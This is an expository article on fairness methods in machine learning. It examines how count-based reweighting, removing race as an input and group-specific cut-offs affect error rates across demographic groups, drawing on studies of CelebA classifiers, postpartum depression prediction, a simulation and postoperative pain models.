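Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why the technique helps. They suspected that it led to a fairer maximum-margin boundary, but the last layer had not reached that boundary even after ten times the usual number of steps. Retraining helped mainly when the new data had a better balance of groups than the original data. A CelebA network fine-tuned with class weights did very poorly on its worst group, but retraining its last layer on class-balanced data raised its worst-group performance to about the level of the best subsampled network. The network had evidently learned to recognise blond hair on men, but its last layer had not used what it learned.

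### Evidence for a fairness claim

A classifier trained with demographic weights may be almost the same as one trained without them, so a developer's statement that weights were used does not show that they changed the finished model. The weighted training loss is also poor evidence of fairness. The large networks in the experiment by Sagawa and colleagues were equally accurate for all groups in the training set, where they labelled every blond man correctly, but they mislabelled most blond men outside it.

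Better evidence comes from comparing the finished model's error rate for each group on new photographs with that of a model trained the same way without weights. This comparison requires group labels, even if training did not use them. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, weighting by group lost 17.2 points, more than the 4.9 points it had gained over ordinary training.

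Comparing the methods also requires enough test photographs in each group. Wang and colleagues cut the CelebA test set to 180 photographs in each of the four groups to make them the same size. At that size, an accuracy of 85 per cent has a margin of error of about five points either way, which is wider than the gaps between weighting by group, subsampling by group and group DRO on CelebA.

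## Predicting postpartum depression: the same weights help or harm depending on the labels

Models that predict illness from medical records are usually much smaller than deep image classifiers, and reweighting can change their predictions a lot. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how accurately the records show who was ill. Researchers have applied count-based reweighting to postpartum depression in several populations, so the results can be compared. Clinicians miss about half of all cases, so the labels are open to doubt. Reweighting appeared to help Black women in one study, but in another it removed an advantage that minority patients had over White patients.

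### Insurance claims with missing diagnoses

In 2021, Yoonyoung Park and colleagues studied nearly 600,000 women on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes, according to HealthExec's *IBM examines best methods to reduce bias around AI in healthcare*. They trained models to predict which women would develop postpartum depression and which would use mental health services. The women's insurance claims showed higher rates of both among White women than among Black women. Park and colleagues then compared the claims with population surveys. Sasseville, Ouellet and colleagues (2025) write in *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* that the comparison suggested clinicians might be slower to assess Black women and detect their symptoms.

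The figures below come from *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022). Disparate impact is the rate of positive predictions for Black women divided by the rate for White women, so 1 means equal rates. The true-positive difference is the share of recorded cases among Black women that the model identifies, minus the same share for White women.

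| Outcome and method | Disparate impact | True-positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, original model | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| Depression, race removed | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| Depression, reweighted | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Service use, original model | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| Service use, race removed | 0.63 | −0.04 |
| Service use, reweighted | 0.85 | −0.02 |

The original depression model flagged Black women at 31% of the rate at which it flagged White women. With reweighting, that figure rose to 79%. Reweighting also did better than removing race from the data, probably because other details in a claim can reveal a patient's race.

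If depression is as common among Black women as among White women but clinicians record it less often in Black women, these changes are in the right direction. But the true-positive difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only women with a recorded diagnosis, and the main concern here is depressed women without one.

### A hospital that screened its patients

*Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) used questionnaire results as labels instead of diagnoses, because access to care affects who gets diagnosed. The data came from 19,430 patients of a Los Angeles hospital that routinely screens everyone who has a live birth. The hospital used the nine-question PHQ-9 until 2022, when it switched to the ten-question EPDS. A patient counted as positive if she scored above the hospital's cut-off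 or reported suicidal thoughts.

In these data, minority patients were more likely than non-Hispanic White patients to screen positive, with an odds ratio of 1.47 on the first questionnaire and 1.38 on the second. Wong and colleagues trained three kinds of model (logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees) on information such as age, race, insurance, birth complications and psychiatric history. They tested each on 100 different splits of the data, with and without count-based weights.

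| Minority patients minus White patients | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of positive predictions | 0.238 | 0.022 |
| False negative rate | −0.184 | 0.018 |

Without weights, the share of cases the models missed was on average 18.4 percentage points lower among minority patients than among White patients. With weights, it was slightly higher. White patients were among the least likely to screen positive, so the formula gave extra weight to those who did. It gave less weight to positive cases in groups with higher rates, which tends to make a model flag fewer people in those groups. Wong and colleagues warn that reweighting may therefore perpetuate bias against minority patients, which they call a potential to "rebias". They report only differences in the false negative rate, so it's unclear how much of the change came from more missed cases among minority patients and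 how much from fewer among White patients.

Reweighting reduced overall performance slightly. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive patient above a randomly chosen negative one, and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC fell in all six comparisons, by 0.004 to 0.026, with the largest drop from 0.635 to 0.609.

The unweighted models also seem to have exaggerated a real difference. If 20 per cent of White patients screened positive, an odds ratio of 1.47 would put the rate for minority patients at about 27 per cent, a gap of 7 points. This odds ratio cannot produce a gap of more than about 10 points, whatever the rate among White patients, yet the models' predictions for the two groups differed by 23.8 points. Part of the excess may come from averaging over groups of different sizes. But a yes-or-no cut-off can also magnify small differences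 in risk. If a model estimates a risk of 51 per cent for everyone in one group and 49 per cent for everyone in another, a cut-off of 50 per cent flags all of the first group and none of the second.

Reweighting corrected an exaggeration, but on the 20 per cent assumption it also hid most of the real difference. The weighted models came closer to equal miss rates, and Wong and colleagues say that accuracy would ideally be equal for all patients. But they saw a risk in the change because minority women already face more missed diagnoses and receive less follow-up care.

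### When equal rates are closer to the truth

Count-based weights give every group the same weighted rate of recorded cases, whether a gap in the records comes from missed diagnoses or from a real difference in illness. The table shows three imaginary populations, each with 1,000 White and 1,000 Black women. Each cell gives the percentage of White women with depression, then the percentage of Black women with depression.

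| Population | True rates | Recorded rates | Weighted rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal illness, more missed cases among Black women | 15 and 15 | 12 and 6 | 9 and 9 |
| More illness among Black women, accurate records | 15 and 20 | 15 and 20 | 17.5 and 17.5 |
| More illness among Black women, some of it missed | 15 and 25 | 15 and 20 | 17.5 and 17.5 |

In the first population, the weights make the two groups' rates equal again by counting each recorded case 1.5 times among Black women and 0.75 times among White women, although both rates are still too low. The 90 Black women with unrecorded depression are still labeled healthy. The model therefore learns about depression in Black women mainly from those who were diagnosed, and it may do badly for others if their symptoms or circumstances differ.

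In the second population, the weights erase a real difference. In the third, they do even more harm, although the labels undercount Black women's cases as in the first. The weights bring the gap closer to the truth only when the true gap is closer to zero than to the recorded gap, so knowing that a group's cases are underrecorded isn't enough to tell whether the weights will help.

The hospital screening data could resemble the third population. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which low-income urban Black women reported milder symptoms on questionnaires than other women with equivalent diagnoses. If that happened in Los Angeles, the recorded difference was smaller than the real difference, and the weights moved the data further from the real one.

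### What the theory of label bias assumes

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) analysed when a learner can recover from labels that undercount one group's cases. In their model, the labels for group A are accurate, but labellers mistake each true case in group B for a non-case with the same probability. The best possible classifier flags the same share of both groups and has the same error rate in both, so the groups have equal base rates.

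Suppose this classifier flags 20 per cent of each group, and that 90 per cent of the people it flags are ill, as are 10 per cent of the rest. The true base rate in each group is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 per cent. If labellers miss half of the cases in group B, only 45 per cent of the people who should be flagged there have a recorded illness. A model trained to make as few errors as possible on these records will therefore flag nobody in group B.

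As one remedy, Blum and Stangl consider increasing the weight of group B's recorded cases until they make up the same share as in group A. Here, raising group B's recorded rate from 13 to 26 per cent requires a weight of 2.35 on each recorded case. Among the people who should be flagged, recorded cases now outweigh non-cases by 0.45 × 2.35 = 1.06 to 0.55, so the model flags them. Among everyone else, recorded cases weigh only 0.05 × 2.35 = 0.12 against 0.95 for non-cases, so the model leaves them unflagged. The weights have recovered the best classifier, although half of the true cases in group B still have the wrong label.

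But the same records could come from a group with accurate labels and a true base rate of 13 per cent. The weights would then make the model flag people of whom 55 per cent were healthy. The result depends on assuming that the base rates are equal. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that the assumption may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend it for others, such as crimes that are about equally common in two groups but lead to very different arrest rates.

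Their main result is about a different remedy, requiring the same true-positive rate in both groups during training. They prove that this recovers the best classifier under a wide range of biases if the labels are not too noisy and group A is large enough. It can work on faulty records if labellers miss cases at random, because the recorded cases are then a fair sample of all cases. The same condition would make the true-positive difference in the Medicaid study reliable, but it fails if, for example, clinicians mostly miss women who rarely see a doctor. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the proof to any data distribution, but still requires the most accurate classifier to be fair already.

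Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from another account of the errors. They assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness condition, such as equal rates across groups. They also assume that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows, as might happen if a prejudiced assessor still tried to be accurate. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the fairness condition is equal rates, their result can be written as

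true odds = recorded odds × a constant for the group

If the constant is 3, a woman with a recorded probability of 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3, has a true probability of 50 per cent. Weighting recorded cases three times as heavily as non-cases therefore has the same effect as training on the true labels, except that it also changes how much each kind of patient influences training. Jiang and Nachum find the constants by training a model, measuring how far it is from meeting the fairness condition, adjusting the weights and training again. They prefer weights to corrected labels partly because a court might regard training on altered labels as training on falsified data.

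The two accounts imply different patterns of missing cases. If labellers miss half of all cases at random, a true risk of 50 per cent appears as 25 per cent, and a true risk of 10 per cent appears as 5 per cent. A weight of 3 restores the 25 per cent to 50 per cent, but raises the 5 per cent to 13.6 per cent instead of 10. Under Jiang and Nachum's assumption, the true risk of 10 per cent would appear as 3.6 per cent, and the same weight would correct both risks. An analyst who knows that the groups have equal rates can therefore still get individual risks wrong.

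### Choosing a model for clinical use

In *Preparing for the bedside*, Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) had to make this kind of judgement about a model that an urban medical centre planned to add to its electronic records. The model would alert clinicians to patients at risk of postpartum depression, so that they could offer education, a social work referral or lifestyle advice. The model's labels came from diagnosis codes and clinicians' notes.

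In the centre's 2019 data, the recorded rate of postpartum depression was about 6.6 per cent among non-White patients and 13.9 per cent among White patients, calculated from the reported ratio of 0.476 and difference of 7.3 percentage points. Liu and colleagues suspected that the records showed who had received treatment rather than who had been ill, so they also calculated weights from a published prevalence of 1 in 7, or 14.3 per cent, which is close to the recorded rate for White patients. One would expect these rates if the groups were equally prone to depression and clinicians missed more than half of the cases among non-White patients, but the rates don't prove that this happened.

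They tested five changes to the model, three of which used count-based weights. The table gives results at their preferred cut-off, a predicted risk of 30 per cent. The first three columns of figures are for the centre's 2019 patients. The last is for a separate research network, in which White and non-White patients had almost identical recorded rates.

| Version | Recorded cases found | Flagged patients with a recorded case | Disparate impact, centre | Disparate impact, network |
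|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 48% | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Race inputs set to zero | 96% | 54% | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Retrained without race | 94% | 70% | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Weights from recorded rates | 66% | 75% | 0.49 | 1.35 |
| Weights from 1 in 7 | 71% | 71% | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| Weights from 1 in 7, without race | 72% | 70% | 0.47 | 1.01 |

At the centre, reweighting did no more than retraining without race to bring the rates of positive prediction closer together, and it missed far more cases. The original model missed 5 of every 100 recorded cases, while the model trained with weights from recorded rates missed 34. The reweighted model still ranked patients by risk about as well as the original, with an AUROC of 0.96, so a lower cut-off might have recovered some of the missed cases.

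Using the published prevalence mainly makes all cases count for more. With the 2019 rates, the ordinary formula gives a weight of about 0.7 to White patients' cases and 1.5 to non-White patients' cases. With a prevalence of 1 in 7, the weights are about 1.0 and 2.2. Either way, cases among non-White patients count 2.1 times as much as those among White patients. The higher weights under the published prevalence may be why the versions that used it found a few more cases.

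In the research network, weights based on recorded rates raised disparate impact from 0.93 to 1.35, above the range of 0.8 to 1.25 that Liu and colleagues considered fair. The network's recorded rates were nearly equal across groups, so weights calculated from its own records would all have been close to 1. The model was probably trained with weights from the medical centre, and those weights overcorrected in a population without the same gap.

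Liu and colleagues chose the version retrained without race. They considered a missed case worse than an unnecessary offer of support, and reviewers from the health system doubted that clinicians would know how to act on race as a predictor. But this model flags non-White patients about half as often as White patients, which almost exactly matches the gap in recorded prevalence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model could perpetuate underdiagnosis if underdiagnosis caused that gap, but they chose it without establishing whether it did.

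Combining all non-White patients may also hide differences in how often clinicians miss cases. In a study of depression during pregnancy reported by Contemporary OB/GYN (2025), Asian subgroups often had a higher risk of undiagnosed depression than Black and Hispanic patients. A single weight for all non-White patients' cases cannot correct such differences.

Studies of depression outside pregnancy give more support to reweighting, at least by the usual measures. *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (Dang, Cascarano and colleagues, 2024) compared five corrections in 32 combinations of dataset, model and patient characteristic, scoring each on a mixture of accuracy and equality in true-positive rates. The paper's own method, which sets different cut-offs for different groups, came first in 18 combinations, reweighting in 12, and removing the characteristic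 in none. In one US survey, reweighting reduced the gap in true-positive rates between income groups from 24.9 to 9.3 percentage points. However, the paper did not examine errors in the labels, so these scores cannot show whether the corrections brought predictions closer to actual illness.

### Weights chosen for a fairness goal

Wong and colleagues suggested that later work optimise the weights for specific goals instead of taking them from a fixed formula. Several of the same researchers tried this in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025). Like count-based reweighting, their method uses one weight for each combination of group and outcome, but it finds the weights by trial and error.

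The search starts with 20 random sets of weights between 0 and 2. It trains a model with each set and measures the model's predictive performance and fairness. It then combines and slightly alters the more successful sets to produce 20 new ones, keeps the best of the old and new, and repeats this for 50 generations. This produces a range of models with different trade-offs between performance and fairness. Saini and colleagues scored each range by how much of the space of possible trade-offs it covered, so ranges with better and more varied results scored higher.

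They compared evolved weights with count-based and equal weights on 11 datasets, including the two sets of screening results from Los Angeles. The table gives the number of datasets on which evolved weights did significantly better than both alternatives.

| Measure of performance | Goal: equal rates of positive prediction | Goal: equal false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
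| AUROC | 7 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

When Saini and colleagues analysed all the datasets together, count-based weights were not clearly better than equal weights for either fairness goal. The comparison somewhat favours evolved weights, because the search tries many weightings while the other methods can vary only the model's random starting point. Saini and colleagues also selected the best trade-offs using the test data, which gives the search's more varied models more chances to do well by luck.

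Evolved weights' two wins for accuracy and equal false negative rates were both on the depression data, and they may be less impressive than they look. A model that flags nobody misses every case in every group, so its false negative rates are equal, and it is highly accurate if most patients screen negative. The search can move towards such a model by giving positive cases very low weights. AUROC doesn't reward this, and when performance was measured by AUROC, evolved weights no longer beat both alternatives on either depression dataset.

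Saini and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with six people in two groups. At first, the model makes positive predictions for three of the four people in group B and nobody in group A. After reweighting, it makes a positive prediction for one person in group B and still for nobody in group A. Accuracy stays at 67 per cent, and the gap in positive prediction rates falls from 75 to 25 percentage points only because group B gets fewer positive predictions. If a positive prediction led to help with depression, one person in group B who needed help would have lost it.

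Choosing equal false negative rates as the goal wouldn't necessarily prevent rebiasing either. The measure Saini and colleagues used counts any departure from the overall rate as unfair, whether a group's cases are missed more or less often. For the Los Angeles patients, improving the score could therefore remove the lower miss rates that minority patients had without weights. To protect those rates, the goal would have to penalise only extra missed cases among minority patients.

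## A simulation of which group bears the cost

In the clinical studies, doubtful labels made it hard to tell whether reweighting had helped or harmed a group. To avoid this problem, Ionescu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Los Angeles hospital study, simulated patients with known outcomes in November 2026. They found that count-based reweighting made models miss more cases in the group with the higher base rate, and the increase was largest when that group was a minority.

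### The simulated patients

Each simulated dataset had 10,000 people in two groups. Everyone had three numerical traits, which largely determined their risk and had the same distribution in both groups. Group B's base rate was always 10 per cent. Group A made up a fifth or half of the dataset and had a base rate of 7, 10 or 13.5 per cent, giving six conditions. To create these base rates, Ionescu and colleagues subtracted 0.7 from group A's log-odds, left them unchanged or added 0.7. The log-odds of a probability p, written logit p, are ln[p / (1 − p)].

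They ran every condition 3,000 times. In each run they trained six kinds of classifier on 7,000 people, with and without weights, and tested them on the other 3,000. Two were logistic regressions, three used decision trees and one was a small neural network. All six used group membership as an input and predicted a positive outcome when the estimated risk was above 50 per cent. A single run would have been weak evidence, because a test set contained only about 81 cases from a minority with a base rate of 13.5 per cent.

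### How the weights change a prediction

Suppose group A is a fifth of the dataset and has a base rate of 13.5 per cent. The overall base rate is then 0.2 × 13.5 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.7 per cent, and the count-based formula gives these weights:

| Group and outcome | Number in 10,000 | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, cases | 270 | 0.79 | 214 |
| Minority, non-cases | 1,730 | 1.03 | 1,786 |
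| Majority, cases | 800 | 1.07 | 856 |
| Majority, non-cases | 7,200 | 0.99 | 7,144 |

After weighting, 10.7 per cent of each group are cases. For people with a true risk of p, the weighted data contain cases and non-cases in the ratio

(weight on cases / weight on non-cases) × p / (1 − p)

A model trained on these data therefore learns the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two weights, which adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026) credits the general rule, that a weight of w on positive cases adds ln w, to Elkan. Writing out the count-based weights gives the shift for each group:

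shift = logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | group)

Here Y = 1 means a person is a case. The shift is −0.26 for the minority and about +0.07 for the majority. This result is exact only in large samples, and only if the logistic regression has the right form, includes group membership and has no penalty on its parameters.

These shifts have the same effect as giving each group a different cut-off. The model's stated cut-off is still 50 per cent for everyone, but a minority patient now needs a true risk of about 57 per cent to get a positive prediction, and a majority patient needs about 48 per cent.

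The minority's weighted base rate changes more because the overall base rate is closer to the majority's. Reweighting brings both groups to 10.7 per cent, which lowers the minority's rate by 2.8 percentage points and raises the majority's by 0.7.

The weights only partly equalise the predictions. Among people with the same traits, the groups differ by 0.7 in log-odds, but the groups' base rates differ by only 0.34 in log-odds because each base rate averages over people with very different risks. The weights come from the base rates, so they remove only about half of the 0.7. In the simulation, the gap in positive prediction rates also fell by about half, from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

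### More missed cases in the minority

With logistic regression, the minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent, which meant 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The majority's rate fell from 41.0 to 38.9 per cent. The gap between the groups narrowed from 10.3 to 2.1 points, and 74 per cent of the narrowing came from the rise in the minority's rate.

The table compares the group with the higher base rate across the four conditions in which the base rates differed.

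| Share of dataset | Base rate, and other group's | Shift in log-odds | Rise in false negative rate (points) | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5% and 10% | −0.26 | 6.1 | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5% and 10% | −0.16 | 3.6 | 48 |
| 50% | 10% and 7% | −0.18 | 5.3 | 53 |
| 80% | 10% and 7% | −0.07 | 2.0 | 20 |

The size of the shift doesn't fully determine the harm. The two groups that made up half of a dataset had similar shifts, but the one with a base rate of 10 per cent lost more of its cases because more of them were close to the cut-off.

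Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every classifier and condition. The reported rates imply that, in a population of 10,000, the weights made the logistic regression miss about 16 more cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority. They also removed about 14 false alarms in the minority and added about 18 in the majority. These changes almost cancel out. Accuracy within the minority would also have fallen by only about 0.1 points, because the drop in false alarms offset most of the additional missed cases.

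When the base rates were equal, the weights changed each group's false negative rate by 0.1 points or less.

### When there was almost no gap to close

When the minority had the higher base rate, all six classifiers missed more of its cases, by 3.9 to 6.2 points. The single decision tree gave the least favourable result for reweighting. Without weights, the minority's false negative rate was 0.3 points lower than the majority's. With weights, it was 4.3 points higher. Nearly all of this change came from the minority's rate, so reweighting made the minority worse off with almost no benefit to the majority.

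A different correction produced a similar pattern on real data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied group-specific cut-offs to already trained models in areas such as lending, education and criminal justice. The cut-offs reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where the groups' positive prediction rates had differed by more than 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where they had differed by less than 5. Four cases is a small sample, but the results also suggest measuring the gap before correcting it.

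### A minority with the lower base rate

Reweighting had the opposite effect when the minority's base rate was 7 per cent and the majority's was 10 per cent. The minority's false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, and the gap in this rate between the groups narrowed from 15.8 to 2.6 points. A rise in the majority's rate accounted for only 15 per cent of the narrowing. The share of minority members who received a positive prediction rose from 4.7 to 6.4 per cent.

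In a population of 10,000, the model would find about 16 more cases in the minority but miss about 16 more in the majority. The majority has far more cases, so the chance that the model misses any given case rises much less there than it falls in the minority. Someone who wants to help a small group that a model overlooks could reasonably accept this trade-off.

### The cost of parity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to demographic parity because even a perfect model fails it when base rates differ, as in the opening section's example. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that, under parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

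If a model flags the same share r of both groups, its error rate is at least |13.5% − r| in the minority and |r − 10%| in the majority. The two error rates add up to at least 3.5 percentage points for any r, so at least one group has an error rate of 1.75% or more.

The choice of r determines which group the model misclassifies. Suppose a perfect model must satisfy parity in the population of 10,000. If it flags 10 per cent of each group, it misses 70 of the minority's 270 cases, and its overall error rate is 0.7 per cent. If it flags 13.5 per cent of each group, it finds every case but raises 280 false alarms in the majority, and its overall error rate is 2.8 per cent. A developer who wants the highest overall accuracy will choose the first option and miss about a quarter of the minority's cases.

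*Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) analyses how to meet a fairness requirement with the smallest loss when predictions are imperfect. When the model uses group membership, the requirement never helps the group that had the higher rate and never harms the other. Under demographic parity, each group's cut-off moves in inverse proportion to its share of the population, so the cut-off for a minority of 20 per cent moves four times as far as the majority's. The burden on small groups is therefore not peculiar to the Kamiran and Calders formula, whose count-based weights moved the minority's effective cut-off about three and a half times as far as the majority's in the simulation.

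Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) report in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that the rule with the greatest immediate benefit applies one risk threshold to everyone, while the best rule that satisfies parity between groups generally needs a different threshold for each group. They studied pretrial detention decisions, where using separate thresholds is a visible policy choice. Count-based reweighting builds a similar choice into training, where users may not notice it.

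The extra missed cases in the simulation came from the shifted cut-offs. The shift would not have affected a perfect model, because no finite shift in log-odds changes a risk of 0 or 100 per cent. Zhao and Gordon's minimum doesn't explain the size of the harm, because the logistic regression's error rates for the two groups already added up to about 14 points without weights, far above the minimum of 3.5, and the weights did not produce full parity.

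Society may still want parity when a difference in base rates is real. Kamiran and Calders give the example of car insurance. Men had more accidents, but in 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge women less.

### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for achieving fairness by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-performing groups down to the level of the worst off. The simulation with logistic regression only partly fits this description. The minority's false negative rate, which started lower, rose towards the majority's, but the majority's rate fell. Reweighting helped if the aim is to reduce the highest false negative rate in any group, which fell from 41.0 to 38.9 per cent. With the decision tree, the highest rate rose by about 4 percentage points.

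The effect can be more extreme in image classifiers. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CelebA with a penalty for unequal true-positive rates between men and women. Stronger penalties narrowed the gap, but accuracy fell for every group, including the worst-served one. A large network already fits its training photographs almost perfectly, so the penalty has little unfairness to correct on them. Making the network worse on new photographs can still narrow the gap, because a classifier that guesses at random has equal true-positive rates for everyone.

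Measuring only the gap between groups cannot distinguish these outcomes from real improvement. Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for the worst-served group. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) scores each method for image classifiers and large vision-language models on both the gap and the damage to performance.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

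If the goal is equal false negative rates, Ionescu and colleagues suggest choosing a cut-off for each group that produces them, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. This doesn't require equal rates of positive prediction, and it leaves the trained model unchanged.

But it may not protect the minority. Yang and colleagues' result also covers equal true-positive rates, which are equivalent to equal false-negative rates. In the simulation, the minority had the higher true-positive rate before weighting, so using the pair of cut-offs with the lowest loss would again raise the minority's cut-off and miss more of its cases.

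A developer could instead leave the minority's cut-off at 50 per cent and lower only the majority's. The formula behind the simulated data implies that a cut-off of about 40 per cent would bring the majority's false negative rate down to the minority's 30.7 per cent. For every 10,000 majority members, the model would find about 100 more cases and raise roughly 125 more false alarms. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* calls this approach "levelling up" and proposes a minimum acceptable level of performance for every group. Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on whether a positive prediction leads to, for example, a conversation with a nurse or an invasive test.

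Using separate cut-offs also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. Yang and colleagues note that anti-discrimination law often prohibits using race or gender this way in credit and employment, though it may be allowed in medicine.

### Limits of the simulation

Ionescu and colleagues did not test separate cut-offs or any other alternative to reweighting. They also used a single cut-off of 50 per cent, although the number of cases lost depends on how many people have risks close to the cut-off. A screening programme would normally use a lower cut-off if missed cases matter more than false alarms.

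The simulated traits were also unusually informative. The logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.96, whereas one of the Los Angeles depression models scored 0.635 before reweighting. With a base rate of 10 per cent, a model that weak would rarely estimate anyone's risk at more than 50 per cent, so the simulation's count of 82 extra missed cases is not a reliable guide to what would happen in a real clinic.

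The simulated traits were independent of group membership, and every model took each person's group as an input. Clinical models often leave out race, but related information such as insurance type can partly stand in for it. Reweighting would then also change predictions for people outside the group who have the same insurance, and might miss group members with different insurance. Yang and colleagues prove that when a model cannot use group membership, a fairness requirement can help or harm either group, or make both worse off.

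## Predicting pain after surgery: fixing one attribute and disturbing another

In the simulation, a person's group could not be predicted from their traits. Real patients' characteristics are linked, as race often is with neighbourhood, so weights chosen for one attribute can change the balance of others. Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues (2023) reported this kind of side effect in *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*. They also reported that weighting by language created a bias where there had been none, but the count-based formula is unlikely to explain that result.

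### The model and its fairness rule

The study used the records of 14,263 adults who had orthopaedic surgery at a Florida hospital between 2011 and 2019. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10, and 61 per cent had high pain, defined as an average above 4 on the day after surgery. Predicting high pain before surgery could prompt doctors to offer a nerve block to someone who would not otherwise get one. The model combined many decision trees and had an AUROC of 0.71.

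Davoudi and colleagues checked seven attributes: age, sex, race, language, health literacy, insurance and neighbourhood deprivation. For each, they divided the model's results for one group by its results for a reference group, such as White patients. They called the model fair if the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.25, a rule borrowed from hiring.

The model failed on age, race, deprivation and insurance. It flagged every patient under 40, although 19 per cent of them had low pain. It failed only one of five measures on race, flagging non-White patients with low pain 1.36 times as often as White patients with low pain.

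The researchers then trained new models, each with weights for one attribute. Weighting by race made the model fairer on race. Weighting by deprivation reduced the bias between neighbourhoods but increased the bias on race. The ratio of positive prediction rates for race, previously 1.22, now also failed. The researchers also trained a model weighted by language.

| Non-English speakers' result divided by English speakers' | Before | After |
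|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.91 | 1.35 |
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| False positive rate | 0.84 | 0.29 |

Davoudi and colleagues call this a deterioration because, under their rule, a large departure from 1 in either direction is unfair. But all three changes favour non-English speakers, the group the weights were meant to help.

### Testing the language result

Only 229 patients, or 1.6 per cent, did not speak English. Of these, 109 had low pain and 120 had high pain. If language and pain were independent, the numbers would be about 90 and 139, so the count-based weights are 90 / 109 = 0.82 and 139 / 120 = 1.16. The weights for English speakers are within half a per cent of 1.

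The log-odds rule from the simulation implies that these weights lower the effective cut-off for non-English speakers from a risk of 50 per cent to about 41 per cent. The model should then flag more of them, whether or not they go on to have high pain, which raises both their true and false positive rates. But the reported false positive ratio fell by about two thirds.

The figures for English speakers are even harder to explain. A true positive rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a ratio of 1.35 means the rate for English speakers was at most 74 per cent. It was 82 per cent before reweighting, and weights this close to 1 should have barely changed it.

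Chance could explain part of the change for non-English speakers. The study tested its models on a quarter of the patients at a time, so each test included about 57 non-English speakers. Accuracy for this group was 66 per cent before weighting, and with so few people that figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The eight-point drop for English speakers was measured across thousands of people, so chance cannot explain it.

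A different weighting scheme is more likely. The paper says in one place that the weights adjust each combination of attribute and outcome, and in another that they depend on the number of patients in each group. The table compares three schemes that might fit this description, all scaled to the same total weight.

| Patients | Number | Count-based | Equal groups | Equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
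| English speakers, low pain | 5,472 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| English speakers, high pain | 8,562 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Non-English speakers, low pain | 109 | 0.82 | 31.1 | 32.7 |
| Non-English speakers, high pain | 120 | 1.16 | 31.1 | 29.7 |

Making the groups count equally would not explain the result for deprivation, because the three deprivation groups were already almost the same size. Their weights would be between 0.97 and 1.03, too close to 1 to reduce any bias.

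A weighting that makes all the cells count equally fits both results better. It gives English speakers with high pain less weight than those with low pain, which raises the effective cut-off for English speakers to about 61 per cent, so the model finds fewer of their high-pain cases. It also gives half the total weight to 229 people, leaving an effective sample size of about 900.

Even under this scheme, the ratio of 1.30 is hard to explain. If accuracy for English speakers stayed near 69 per cent, that ratio implies about 90 per cent for non-English speakers. A model could reach that accuracy on patients in its training data, but it would be surprising on new patients. The language result is therefore better evidence about extreme weights on a tiny group than about the count-based formula.

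### How weights for one attribute affect another

Count-based weights can still create a gap on an attribute they ignore. Suppose there are 1,000 White and 1,000 non-White patients, and 60 per cent of each group have high pain. Pain is more common in deprived areas, and in this example most non-White patients live outside them.

| Patients | Number | High pain | High pain after weighting by area |
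|---|---|---|---|
| White, deprived area | 800 | 65% | 57% |
| White, other area | 200 | 40% | 48% |
| Non-White, deprived area | 200 | 80% | 74% |
| Non-White, other area | 800 | 55% | 63% |

The weights bring the rate to 60 per cent in both kinds of area, down from 68 in deprived areas and up from 52 elsewhere. Because most White patients live in deprived areas, the overall rate for White patients falls to 55 per cent, while the non-White rate rises to 65 per cent. The racial difference already existed within each kind of area, but the difference between areas had hidden it.

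If 800 of the non-White patients lived in deprived areas instead, and 800 of the White patients lived elsewhere, the same method would help on both attributes. The racial gap would shrink from 30 points to 11.

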